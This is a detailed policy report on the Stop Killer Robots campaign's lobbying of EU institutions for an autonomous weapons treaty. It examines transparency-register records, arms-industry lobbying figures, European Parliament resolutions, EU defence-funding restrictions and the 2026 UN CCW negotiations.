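# Stop Killer Robots and the European Union: lobbying for an autonomous weapons treaty and against the AI Act's military exclusion

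## The campaign, the EU institutions and the public lobbying record

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The coalition formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in 2013. Most of its work takes place around the United Nations in Geneva and New York. In the European Union, it has sought support for the treaty and, with partner groups, argued against wholly excluding military and national-security AI from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. No such treaty exists yet. ABC News, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reported that the latest UN talks ended in November with a plan for further talks and no firm commitment.

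At the end of 2025 the coalition had 301 member organisations in 76 countries, a tenth more than a year before, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*. A steering committee of nine members governs it, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Dutch peace organisation PAX. The coalition's undated *About Us* web page lists twelve committee members, adding Norwegian People's Aid, Privacy International and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International. The same page lists five staff and a communications consultant. The staff live in Geneva, London and Ontario, and none live in Brussels.

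For most of its life the campaign had no working legal entity of its own. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021, and Mines Action Canada, another member, managed its money and staff for several years. The campaign incorporated as a Swiss association in 2023, but the association was inactive through 2024, with no funds or staff, and started operating only in August 2025. Before then, people who spoke for the campaign worked for or belonged to other organisations, so a search of EU records for its earlier lobbying has to include those organisations' names.

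The coalition's name is still an unreliable guide to who is acting. The secretariat in Geneva runs the campaign, but the member organisations have their own budgets and priorities and do much of the work in national capitals. Groups outside the coalition may also make the same demands under the same slogan. In its petition *Stop Killer Robots* (2026), for example, WeMove Europe asks European heads of state and government to lead the way into treaty negotiations, but states no link with the campaign's secretariat.

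### Autonomous weapons and human control

States have not agreed on a legal definition of an autonomous weapon system. Under the usual working definition, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it selects and strikes targets without a person approving each one. If soldiers launch a small armed drone over a road, and an operator watches its camera, picks out a truck and orders the strike, the drone is remotely controlled, however much software helps it fly. If the soldiers instead instruct the drone to look for military trucks, and its software matches a shape on the road to a stored pattern and dives without anyone approving that particular truck, the drone is autonomous. The soldiers who launched it did not choose that truck, and they may not know when or exactly where the drone will strike.

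Stop Killer Robots wants the law to require meaningful human control, which means that people must understand, limit and answer for each use of force. A drone's crew, for example, would have to know what its sensors are likely to mistake for a military truck, and confine the drone to a place and period in which they can foresee what it will encounter. A commander would have to answer for the result. The campaign wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons, in particular those that target people, and regulates others.

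The EU debate has sometimes confused two definitions of autonomous weapons. In *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018), Stop Killer Robots described the weapons it opposed as ones that "would select and attack targets without further human intervention". The European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) defined lethal autonomous weapon systems as weapons without meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. Under the campaign's wording, a drone that selects and attacks targets on its own within tight limits is an autonomous weapon, and the law must still settle whether armies may use it. Under Parliament's wording, the same drone is not an autonomous weapon if the controls on it are good enough. Two governments using different definitions could therefore both support a ban on "autonomous weapons" and still disagree about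 most of the actual weapons.

### What the EU institutions can decide

The member states negotiate and join arms treaties themselves, so no EU institution can make the treaty that the campaign wants. The EU can at most unite them behind a common position. That decision belongs to the Council, where ministers of the 27 governments meet. Its decisions on foreign and defence policy normally need unanimity, so a single government can usually block them. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, can state its view and make recommendations on foreign and defence policy, but these do not bind the Council.

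The European Commission, the EU's executive, has little say in arms-control diplomacy, but it manages the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research and development. Sédou (2025), in *Unveiling Europe’s arms industry lobbying*, puts the fund at €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. Parliament and Council write the fund's rules together, so MEPs have a binding vote on a military matter.

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council must both agree to the text. The three institutions made the AI Act this way, including the article that excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The EU treaties reserve national security to each member state, which limits how far an EU law could go in these areas.

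A small campaign that wants a weapons treaty thus has good reason to focus on national foreign and defence ministries, and to lobby in Brussels mainly when a law or a parliamentary vote is under way. The EU's lobbying database gives only a partial record of such work, because it does not include meetings at ministries in Madrid or Helsinki.

### The campaign in the register and the meeting lists

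The Transparency Register is a database where organisations that try to influence the Parliament, the Council or the Commission enter themselves and their activities. In the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, the three institutions describe registration as mandatory under an agreement in force since 1 July 2021. Daniel Freund (2026), a German Green MEP, writes that it is not legally mandatory and that there are no effective sanctions. Both descriptions are fair, because the institutions have agreed to withhold certain kinds of access, such as meetings with commissioners, from unregistered lobbyists, but no law punishes an organisation for not registering.

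A registrant gives its aims, the EU policies it follows and the number of people who work on them. A company also estimates its yearly spending on EU lobbying, while a body without commercial interests gives its whole budget and main sources of funding, however little it spends on EU lobbying. When this was still a proposal, the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT), a group of peace organisations, complained in a letter to Commissioner Věra Jourová that the rule would overstate the lobbying of non-profit groups like itself compared with that of private companies. ENAAT published the letter as *Lobby transparency* (2022).

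Web searches turn up no register entry for Stop Killer Robots, but the campaign may have one, since web searches do not query the register's own database. This report therefore has no registration number or date to cite, and no declared interests, staff, funding or Commission meetings to compare with the campaign's accounts. Two large members of the campaign, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, are in the register, but both lobby the EU on human rights across the world, so their totals would be almost no guide to lobbying on weapons.

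Web searches found no published meeting with an MEP or the Commission under the campaign's own name, though the full databases might list one that the searches missed. MEPs have had to publish certain meetings with lobbyists since July 2019. In November 2023, the European Parliament extended this duty to all scheduled meetings on parliamentary business with interest representatives or with diplomats and other representatives of non-EU countries.

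Some meetings may be missing from the databases. MEPs who fail to publish a meeting usually face no consequences, according to Raphaël Kergueno of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, cited in *Defence sector intensifies lobbying efforts in the EU Parliament, new data shows* (Soler and Dell'Anna, 2025). Ninety MEPs declared no meetings in the first year of the current term. Published entries can also be hard to use. According to The Good Lobby's *Who is the new EU Parliament meeting*, many have descriptions as vague as "exchange of views", and MEPs often fail to link them to the register. The European Parliament warns users that a search by register number will miss meetings that members typed in as free text.

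A second difficulty, specific to coalitions, is that a member organisation that meets an MEP will normally appear under its own name. The unofficial website MP of the Week copies the declarations of individual MEPs. Its *Nacho SÁNCHEZ AMOR* (2026) lists 266 meetings of a Spanish Socialist. Human Rights Watch appears at least three times, on Kyrgyzstan, India and EU support to Ukraine, but other entries read only "Human Rights NGO representatives" or something similar, without identifying the organisations. MP of the Week's *Cecilia STRADA* (2026) lists 93 meetings of an Italian MEP from the same political group, including one with Amnesty International and three other organisations about minorities in Egypt. Strada also declared two contacts with Handicap International about landmines and one with the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh about the EU's funding and export of high-risk AI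 systems. The lists therefore do include contacts about weapons and AI in conflict, but the campaign's name is not among Strada's 93 entries. These two MEPs, out of some seven hundred, illustrate the difficulty but are not a representative sample.

Germany's national lobbying register shows how a member organisation can disclose its link to the campaign. In the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Verbot von Autonomen Waffensystemen* (2024), the German section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom declares that it seeks a ban on autonomous weapon systems as part of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. However, the entry concerns the German parliament and government and is not a substitute for a declaration in Brussels.

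### What the campaign reports about itself

Stop Killer Robots' own account of 2025 fits this thin record, as it names no work aimed at the EU institutions. It describes statements and delegations at the UN, an investors' appeal with the Italian fund manager Etica Funds, and a pledge that 41 parliamentarians signed in eight countries, including Germany and Italy. It also reports that two Spanish campaigners met their defence minister, Margarita Robles. The section on parliamentarians and "regional organisations" covers a seminar in Bogotá with the Organization of American States.

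This pattern goes back to at least 2018. Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe*, published that year, describes a trip to Helsinki by Noel Sharkey, who chairs a founding member of the coalition, to address a parliamentary seminar and meet representatives of Finland's major parties. Finnish organisations arranged the meetings. Such a visit may well affect what a government later says in the Council, but the EU register would not show it.

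Annual reports are selective, and the AI Act was already law by 2025, so an omission from that year's report proves little about earlier years. It may prove little about later years either, because the campaign's new agenda is closer to the EU's civilian AI rules than its original one was. In the same report, the executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, announces that the campaign has widened its scope from autonomous weapons to AI-enabled targeting and decision-support systems, and wants to break down the separation between civilian and security uses of AI.

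The campaign's budget is modest, and most of its funding in 2025 came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva. Between August and December 2025 the new association took in CHF 1,199,228 (a franc was then worth slightly more than a euro), about 60 per cent of it in donations and nearly all the rest in grants. It spent only about CHF 481,000 in that period. The largest item was media and communications, at about CHF 111,000, followed closely by staff. The association gave CHF 68,000 to national programmes and recorded less than CHF 2,000 under "advocacy missions", and its accounts have no line for the EU.

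### The arms companies' declarations

Arms manufacturers are much easier to find in the public lobbying record. Soler and Dell'Anna reported that the seven largest EU defence companies together spent up to €5.5 million on lobbying the EU institutions in 2023, 34 per cent more than the year before. Companies declare their spending as a range, and the ranges that Sédou, of the European Network Against Arms Trade, took from the register for the same seven companies add up to between €4.65 million and €5.5 million.

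| Company | Declared EU lobbying costs, 2023 | Lobbyists (full-time equivalent) | Commission meetings, Dec 2014 to Apr 2025 | MEP meetings, Jul 2019 to Apr 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | €1.75–2.0 million | 5.3 | 335 | 128 |
| Saab | €800,000–900,000 | 4.0 | 20 | 12 |
| Thales | €700,000–800,000 | 4.5 | 43 | 21 |
| Rheinmetall | €500,000–600,000 | 4.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Safran | €400,000–500,000 | 5.0 | 37 | 39 |
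| Leonardo | €300,000–400,000 | 5.0 | 75 | 38 |
| Naval Group | €200,000–300,000 | 1.5 | 12 | 6 |

In *Wie Rüstungskonzerne Europas Sicherheitspolitik beeinflussen* (How Arms Companies Influence Europe's Security Policy), published in November 2025, Attac Österreich put the combined lobbying budgets of the ten largest arms companies at €7.2 million for 2024, compared with at most €6.6 million in 2023 for the ten companies on Sédou's list. Attac, which campaigns against rearmament, also counted 89 meetings between the Commission and arms lobbyists in 2025 up to October, against 15 with trade unions, NGOs and academics on the same subjects.

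Even these sums are not large by Brussels standards. The 173 companies and industry associations that report spending €1 million or more a year on lobbying declared a total of €381.75 million (LobbyControl, 2026). Of the seven arms companies in the table, only Airbus would have met the €1 million threshold in 2023.

Transparency International's figures, which Soler and Dell'Anna used, show 197 meetings with MEPs on defence between June 2024 and June 2025, against 78 in the whole previous five-year term. Part of that increase probably comes from the wider duty to publish meetings. Sédou's count gives Airbus alone 128 meetings, far more than the handful that Transparency International attributes to it, most likely because one count covers only meetings about defence and the other covers all meetings.

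The companies' €5.5 million and the campaign's CHF 1.2 million are not comparable, so they do not show that the industry outspends the campaign by four or five to one. The companies' figure covers a full year and only their EU lobbying, while the campaign's is five months' income for its work everywhere, more than half of it still unspent at the end of the year. The campaign's figure also excludes what Human Rights Watch, PAX or Amnesty spend on the issue from their own budgets. A good part of what Airbus spends must concern airliners and satellites, and a company's declared total does not show whether it ever raised autonomous weapons with an official or which position it took.

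## The case for a treaty and the European Parliament's resolutions

The European Parliament voted for a ban on autonomous weapons less than a year after Stop Killer Robots launched publicly, and has called for one several times since. However, MEPs have not always shared the campaign's definition of these weapons or asked for a treaty.

Stop Killer Robots now wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, prohibit any others that people cannot meaningfully control, and regulate the rest. The first prohibition would cover a sentry gun that fires at anyone its heat sensor detects. The second would cover a drone whose software kept changing what counts as a target after launch, because its crew could not know what it would hit. The truck-hunting drone from the previous section might stay legal, but only with limits on its use. By contrast, the campaign's 2018 appeal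 to EU governments asked for a treaty to "prohibit fully autonomous weapons" and did not discuss regulating others.

### The arguments for a treaty and the objections

Campaigners want a treaty because a government can ignore guidelines or a political declaration without breaking any law. A treaty would oblige the states that join to write its prohibitions into national law, so that courts could try people who broke them. However, the strongest military powers may not join. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) group warned in a draft resolution, the European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), that with too many "self-imposed restrictions" the EU risked "losing a technological edge" to powers that accepted none.

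Supporters of a treaty usually cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which all but ended the open trade in these mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. That precedent is weaker now that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty. They have done so since December 2025 because they want the option of using mines against a Russian invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, including from some of the EU governments whose support the campaign needs.

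The argument from dignity is mainly about weapons that target people. Such a weapon reduces a person to sensor data, such as a heat signature or a way of moving, and kills whoever fits the pattern. Campaigners hold that this is wrong even when the match is correct, because nobody has considered whether that person should die. Critics point out that nobody considers each victim of an artillery shell either, and that a machine that made fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers would save civilians. The campaign replies that a soldier can notice a surrender or decide not to fire, and that the promise of fewer mistakes is still mostly a prediction. Better technology could prove that prediction right. The point about soldiers' judgment would still stand, but it will persuade only those who think that the manner of a killing matters as well as the number of dead.

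Campaigners argue that if the truck-hunting drone hit a school bus, there might be nobody to hold responsible for the deaths. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and the crew neither chose the bus nor knew that the software would mistake it for a truck. Defenders of the existing law reply that commanders are already responsible for launching a weapon recklessly, and states for whatever their forces do. This covers plain cases, such as sending an untested drone over a town, but not a commander who took reasonable care and trusted the manufacturer's test results. A state's liability also seldom leads to a trial or to compensation for the families. The campaign would address the problem before launch by forbidding commanders to use a weapon when they cannot foresee what it will strike.

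How much a commander can foresee depends partly on engineering. Software trained on examples can fail on scenes unlike them, and an enemy will try to create such scenes. According to Stop Killer Robots, the Dutch government held in 2018 that good programming before deployment was enough human control. Most states also have a legal duty to review new weapons before using them. The campaign objects that tests cover only the conditions testers have thought of, and that governments review their own weapons, usually in secret. It therefore also wants limits on use, so that an unforeseen failure does less damage. An army that wants a reliable weapon will impose some of these limits anyway, so the two sides are closer on this point than their slogans make them seem.

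### Parliament's texts from 2014 to 2022

The European Parliament first called for a ban on autonomous weapons in its *Resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014), which it adopted on 27 February 2014 by 534 votes to 49, with 10 abstentions. Five political groups, from the EPP to the radical left, had tabled the text together as the *Joint motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014). Most of it deals with remotely piloted aircraft and targeted killings.

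One of the resolution's six requests to the EU's foreign policy chief, the member states and the Council was to "ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons". This was nearly the campaign's demand at the time, but MEPs did not ask for a treaty, so governments could have met the request with national bans. The size of the majority is also a poor guide to support for the ban, since many MEPs were presumably voting on drone strikes.

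Parliament returned to the subject in 2018. In its round-up of that year, Stop Killer Robots lists a resolution of 5 July that called for a ban and passed by 390 votes to 103, with 110 abstentions. On 12 September, MEPs adopted another resolution by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. It is the only one of these texts wholly about autonomous weapons, and six groups tabled it, again including the EPP.

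The September resolution asked the Council and the member states to adopt a common position before the UN meeting that November, "as a matter of urgency" (quoted in Conn, 2018, *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*). It also asked them to work towards negotiations on a legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons. Parliament had now adopted the campaign's demand for a treaty, but the resolution defined these weapons as ones without meaningful human control, so the prohibition would cover only those. Today's campaign would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, even if their users had them under tight control.

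The EPP's draft, written a week before the vote, contained no call for a treaty. It proposed to call a weapon autonomous only if its makers had designed it to modify its own logic, disregard its original task and change its rules of engagement without human interaction. Hardly any army would order such a weapon, so armies would have lost nothing from a ban. The groups' joint text instead used the absence of meaningful human control, a real concession to the Greens and the left. The EPP kept its statement that EU forces operated no lethal autonomous weapons but dropped the same claim about the EU's allies. With that statement in the resolution, MEPs were not asking any European army to give up a weapon it had.

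Some MEPs still objected that a ban would endanger Europe if other powers did not adopt one, or would harm civilian research (Psaledakis, 2018). Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, told Parliament that the issue was not science fiction and that she meant to put it on the EU defence ministers' agenda. *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that she hoped for a solution "both prudent and innovative". She offered further discussion, well short of the treaty negotiations MEPs had requested.

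Support appeared to collapse on 20 January 2021, when Parliament adopted a report on the civil and military uses of AI by only 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. The passages on weapons were not much milder than before. According to the official summary, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*, MEPs repeated their demand for a common position and for effective negotiations on a prohibition, and insisted on an EU-wide strategy against lethal autonomous weapons and a ban on "killer robots". Somewhat confusingly, the same text says that such systems should be a last resort and are lawful only under strict human control. A government that wanted to keep some of them could quote that passage in its favour.

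The narrow vote does not mean that more than two hundred MEPs had turned against a treaty. The report also covered the use of AI in courts, a possible moratorium on facial recognition, social scoring, health care and driverless cars. The final vote was on the whole report, so an MEP who wanted the treaty could have voted no over facial recognition. The report's author may also have affected the vote. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence* (2021) names him as Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, with which the other groups often avoided cooperating. Parliament's membership had also changed, with an election in 2019 and the departure of the British members in 2020. A separate vote on the treaty paragraph would be a much better measure of support for a treaty than the final tally.

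The 2022 report of the special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age passed easily, by 495 votes to 34 with 102 abstentions, but it has little to do with weapons and mostly concerns competitiveness, data and digital infrastructure. In the European Parliament's summary, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, MEPs express concern about military research on autonomous weapons and note how hard it is to agree worldwide on minimum standards for responsible use. The summary doesn't mention a ban or a request to the Council for a treaty. *Defence and artificial intelligence* (Clapp, 2025), a briefing by Parliament's research service, says the special committee called for international regulation of these weapons and describes Parliament's overall position as support for both regulation and a prohibition.

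The September 2018 vote is therefore the only fair measure of support in Parliament for a treaty, and it took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the rearmament that followed.

### The campaign's part in the votes

The Greens/EFA group, an alliance of Greens and regionalist parties, says it initiated the 2018 resolution and pressed other groups for months to agree to a debate. It made these claims in *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018), a press release from the day before the vote. The release mentions the campaign and its 70 member organisations in 30 countries only as background. The resolution's preamble names the campaign, alongside the International Committee of the Red Cross, among the bodies whose statements Parliament had considered. MEPs therefore knew of the campaign and were willing to cite it, but these mentions do not show that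 it drafted anything or won any votes.

Stop Killer Robots has not claimed credit for the Parliament's resolutions. Its report on the 2018 vote and its earlier report, *European Parliament resolution a first*, both name the Greens/EFA group as sponsor and mention no briefing, letter or meeting with MEPs by the campaign. Advocacy groups seldom leave out their own successes, so this is some evidence that the secretariat played a small part, though campaigners sometimes prefer to let politicians take the credit. The parliamentarians' pledge of 2025 came too late to affect any of these votes.

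The activity of member organisations is better documented. PAX, a co-founder of the campaign, released an animated film and a report with eight objections to autonomous weapons in the week of the 2014 vote. It published another report, on the positions of European states, around the time of the 2018 vote. This material was useful to sympathetic MEPs, but the timing alone does not show that any of them used it.

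The best evidence of the campaign's influence is Parliament's vocabulary. Article 36, a British organisation that helped to found the campaign, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into this debate in 2013. The phrase was missing from Parliament's 2014 resolution, but by 2018 even the EPP's draft used it, though with a weaker definition.

The campaign was one of several outside influences on the 2018 resolution. The resolution cites open letters from more than 3,000 researchers and from 116 founders of technology companies, as well as a pledge by 240 technology organisations, according to *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2018) by CHAI, an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. It also draws on the work of Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, according to *UP Law research underpins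 resolution by European Parliament to ban killer robots* (2018) by his university, the University of Pretoria. PAX's *Crunch Time* (2019) reports that the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, had backed a ban in 2017. Given these other influences, the Greens might well have obtained a similar resolution without any approach from the campaign's secretariat.

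### The bar on EU funding

MEPs' opposition to autonomous weapons has had one binding result. The regulation that set up the European Defence Fund in 2021 bars the fund from financing the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over target selection and attack decisions in strikes against humans.

The Greens/EFA group had asked for such a rule in a September 2018 press release, and MEPs said in the resolution that they were willing to take the same position on the fund as on an earlier defence programme. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on the fund in February 2019. Greens/EFA was unhappy with most of the deal but claimed the rule as its success in *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry* (2019). Two months later, after Parliament had approved the fund, the group traced the rule back to the 2018 vote in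 *European Defence Fund boost for the defence industry with no Parliamentary scrutiny* (2019). The sequence of events fits that claim, but six groups supported the resolution, and the rule became law only because national governments also accepted it.

The bar was not very hard for states to accept because it applies to EU grants, so each state can still develop, buy and use such weapons with its own money. Because of the word "possibility", a drone with a fully autonomous mode might also qualify for a grant if its operator could choose to approve each strike. The bar does not cover weapons that attack only objects, and it is unclear whether it covers the truck-hunting drone, since trucks have drivers. The clause also expressly allows funding for early warning systems and for countermeasures with a defensive purpose, such as a system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person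 could react. The campaign's proposed ban on weapons that target people would give developers none of the flexibility that the word "possibility" gives them.

The bar has reappeared in newer legislation. In March 2026 the Commission proposed AGILE, a €115 million programme to help small companies develop new defence products quickly during 2027. National ambassadors added lethal autonomous systems to the list of things AGILE may not fund when they settled the Council's negotiating position in June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States adopt EU Council mandate to negotiate with European Parliament*. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in July, according to Eunews (2026). The agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* (2026), has the same restriction and exceptions as the fund. The governments added the restriction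 themselves, four years into the war in Ukraine, which suggests that they now regard it as a normal condition of EU money.

The Commission must ensure that the rule creates no "undue administrative burden" for applicants and causes no delay. Under the fast procedure, the Commission can award a grant based on a company's own declaration that it is eligible, but must complete its checks before paying. It is not yet clear how strictly officials will examine a small drone company's software under these conditions.

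A treaty would make the funding bar much stronger. AGILE also excludes any product whose development, production or use international law prohibits, and its preamble makes the eligibility of new weapons depend on how that law develops. If EU states joined the treaty the campaign wants, the weapons it prohibited would lose AGILE funding without another vote in Parliament.

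## What EU governments and the Council accept at the UN talks

All 27 EU governments accept that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons, and at least 15 have said they are ready to negotiate rules. The EU's common position does not call for a treaty.

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 states parties. The convention restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as one banning blinding lasers. The treaty Stop Killer Robots wants could become another protocol. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. From 2024 to September 2026, a group of government experts worked on the "rolling text", a draft list of elements for an instrument. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised the text as the talks went on.

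### The EU's common position

Each EU country is a party to the convention, but the EU itself has been an observer since 1995, according to Magnus Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). It can speak and submit papers, but it takes no part in consensus decisions, so it cannot block them.

Diplomats from the 27 governments agree in a Council working group on what the EU will say. The EU treaties oblige members to uphold the agreed position at international conferences but leave them free to take their own positions on anything it does not settle. Austria can therefore press for an autonomous weapons treaty that the EU has not endorsed.

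The European Union (2025) set out its position in a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting that November. It wants "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over lethal autonomous weapons, and wants people to remain accountable for decisions to use force. It supports a "two-tier approach" of prohibiting some of these weapons and regulating the others. It names the CCW as the relevant forum, calls the engagement of the major military powers essential, and expects "concrete results by the end of 2026".

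The working paper leaves open whether the results should include a treaty and which weapons belong in which tier. The *EU Statement – UN General Assembly 1st Committee* referred only to "possible prohibition and regulation". The working paper contains no ban on weapons that target people, which is one of the campaign's main demands, and no plan for what to do if a single country blocks the results. Eight other countries joined the paper, including Ukraine, which is at war and may have accepted this position because it would not yet have to give up any weapon.

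### The governments ready to negotiate

In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), 42 states told the expert group that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Fourteen were EU members: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden. All but Austria and Ireland are in NATO. Hungary joined the statement as the fifteenth EU member that November, when Brazil (2025) and four other countries, including Belgium and Ireland, resubmitted it as a working paper.

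The campaign's research site, Automated Decision Research, has kept count since then. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) puts the total at 46 states at the end of 2025 and 76 by 4 September 2026. Many of the 30 new states probably joined through a joint statement by the African Group, so the increase may not include any EU governments.

The signatories of the 2025 statement said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW" on the basis of the rolling text. They did not say that the instrument had to be legally binding, set a deadline or promise to negotiate elsewhere if the convention failed. Automated Decision Research notes that some of the 76 have not explicitly supported a legal instrument. The statement was still a gain for supporters of a treaty, because France and Germany had now accepted a text containing prohibitions as a starting point. The statement also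 credits non-governmental organisations with improving the text, but names none.

The text became weaker after the 76 states had endorsed earlier versions. The experts adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September 2026, and governments discussed it at a preparatory meeting the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* provides an automatic transcript of that meeting. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to exercise human control in practice. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the result a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

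### The arguments between governments

At the same meeting, Austria asked for negotiations on a protocol. Ireland also favours a binding instrument. Austria's delegate argued that another mandate for discussion would settle none of the remaining disputes, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. The second argument is more persuasive. Every state at the talks accepts that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but Russia's delegate said that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. If states do that, accepting the same laws will do little to restrain them.

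France was more flexible. Its delegate said the next mandate could be for negotiations on a future instrument, but that France would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Germany has also endorsed negotiations on "an instrument", which can mean either a treaty or guidelines.

Their approach makes sense if governments find it easier to agree on the legal form once they know what the rules would be. France listed several matters the experts had not settled, such as legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. Government lawyers are unlikely to recommend a binding text before such points are clear. The United States, which wants more time for technical and legal work, is also more likely to stay in talks that do not commit it to a treaty in advance. But this approach also lets opponents of a treaty take part for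 years without conceding anything.

Twelve EU governments had not signed either version of the joint statement by the end of 2025: Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. This does not prove that they oppose negotiations. The Netherlands, for example, was chairing the talks and had reason to stay neutral.

EU governments near Russia have military reasons to hesitate. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and a drone that can finish its attack without an operator is much harder to stop. A small country may also hope to deter a larger neighbour with many cheap weapons that need few soldiers. If it joined a treaty that Russia refused, it would have to give up some of these weapons while Russia kept all of its own. This risk is also the best argument for insisting that the major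 powers take part.

Stop Killer Robots draws the opposite conclusion from the war in Ukraine. In its August 2026 briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, it cites the deployment of autonomous weapons there as a reason to hurry. It argues that if some states refuse to join, those that still value international law must make the rules without them, to protect civilians and the law itself. The treaty it wants might also let armies keep the truck-hunting drone.

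That reply is only partly convincing. The campaign would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and drones in Ukraine often attack soldiers on foot, so it is asking countries on Russia's border for a real sacrifice. The rolling text would require much less of them because, as Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* points out, it contains no such prohibition. Finland signed the joint statement even though it has the EU's longest border with Russia and has left the landmine treaty.

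### The Seventh Review Conference

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, and the convention's parties had to choose the next one at their Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. On 23 October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries had earlier proposed to finish in 2027. The campaign also wanted a strict one-year deadline. It said states should reject any mandate that specified no outcome or aimed at less than a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

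On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". No EU government voted against the resolution; the five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Stop Killer Robots (2025) had called the previous year's resolution "modest" and complained that it did not reflect most states' wish to start negotiations urgently. The new resolution came much closer to what the campaign wanted, but it again left the legal form open and could not bind the CCW.

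WeMove Europe's petition for treaty negotiations dates from the same month and goes further than the EU's common position. There is no sign that Stop Killer Robots, which runs its own petition, took part in it.

Shortly before the conference, a dispute over procedure put discussion of Schialer's proposal at risk. At two CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November, Russia refused to approve the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and in "a non-politicised manner". It also wanted the chair to be required to stop all observers from speaking if any state complained of a breach. These rules would have affected campaigners too, but Løvold reports that Russia's target was the EU, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The EU's 27 member governments would have kept their own right to speak.

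Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council, said the conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany objected that they would upend the powers of the conference president, and the United States also objected to them. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

Despite the dispute, the parties agreed at the Review Conference, in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". Diplomats can draft a treaty under either word. The omission of Schialer's explicit goal of a protocol matters more, because the result could now be either a protocol or the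 voluntary guidelines that the United States and Russia prefer.

The campaign called the mandate "watered-down", and by the standard the campaign had set in October, states should have rejected it. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward in a press release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The mandate goes further than the previous one, which asked only for elements of an instrument, but any party can still block the final text.

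Midway through the conference, the campaign announced its own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The number is plausible. The broadcaster Swissinfo, as summarised by Ziegler, also reported that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban, though it may have relied on the campaign's figures. But an "instrument" could regulate most autonomous weapons and ban only a few, so the 98 did not necessarily support the ban that Swissinfo describes. The campaign's long-running total of supporters already stood at 130, so the 98 are presumably only the states that declared their support at the conference, perhaps in some cases through a group. Any of the parties among them could have blocked a mandate that did not require a binding instrument, but none did.

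### Staying in the convention or leaving it

Supporters of the CCW point out that its parties include the United States, Russia, China and India, and that new rules made without them would not cover some of the most powerful armies. Even South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September that spreading the talks over several forums could deepen divisions between states.

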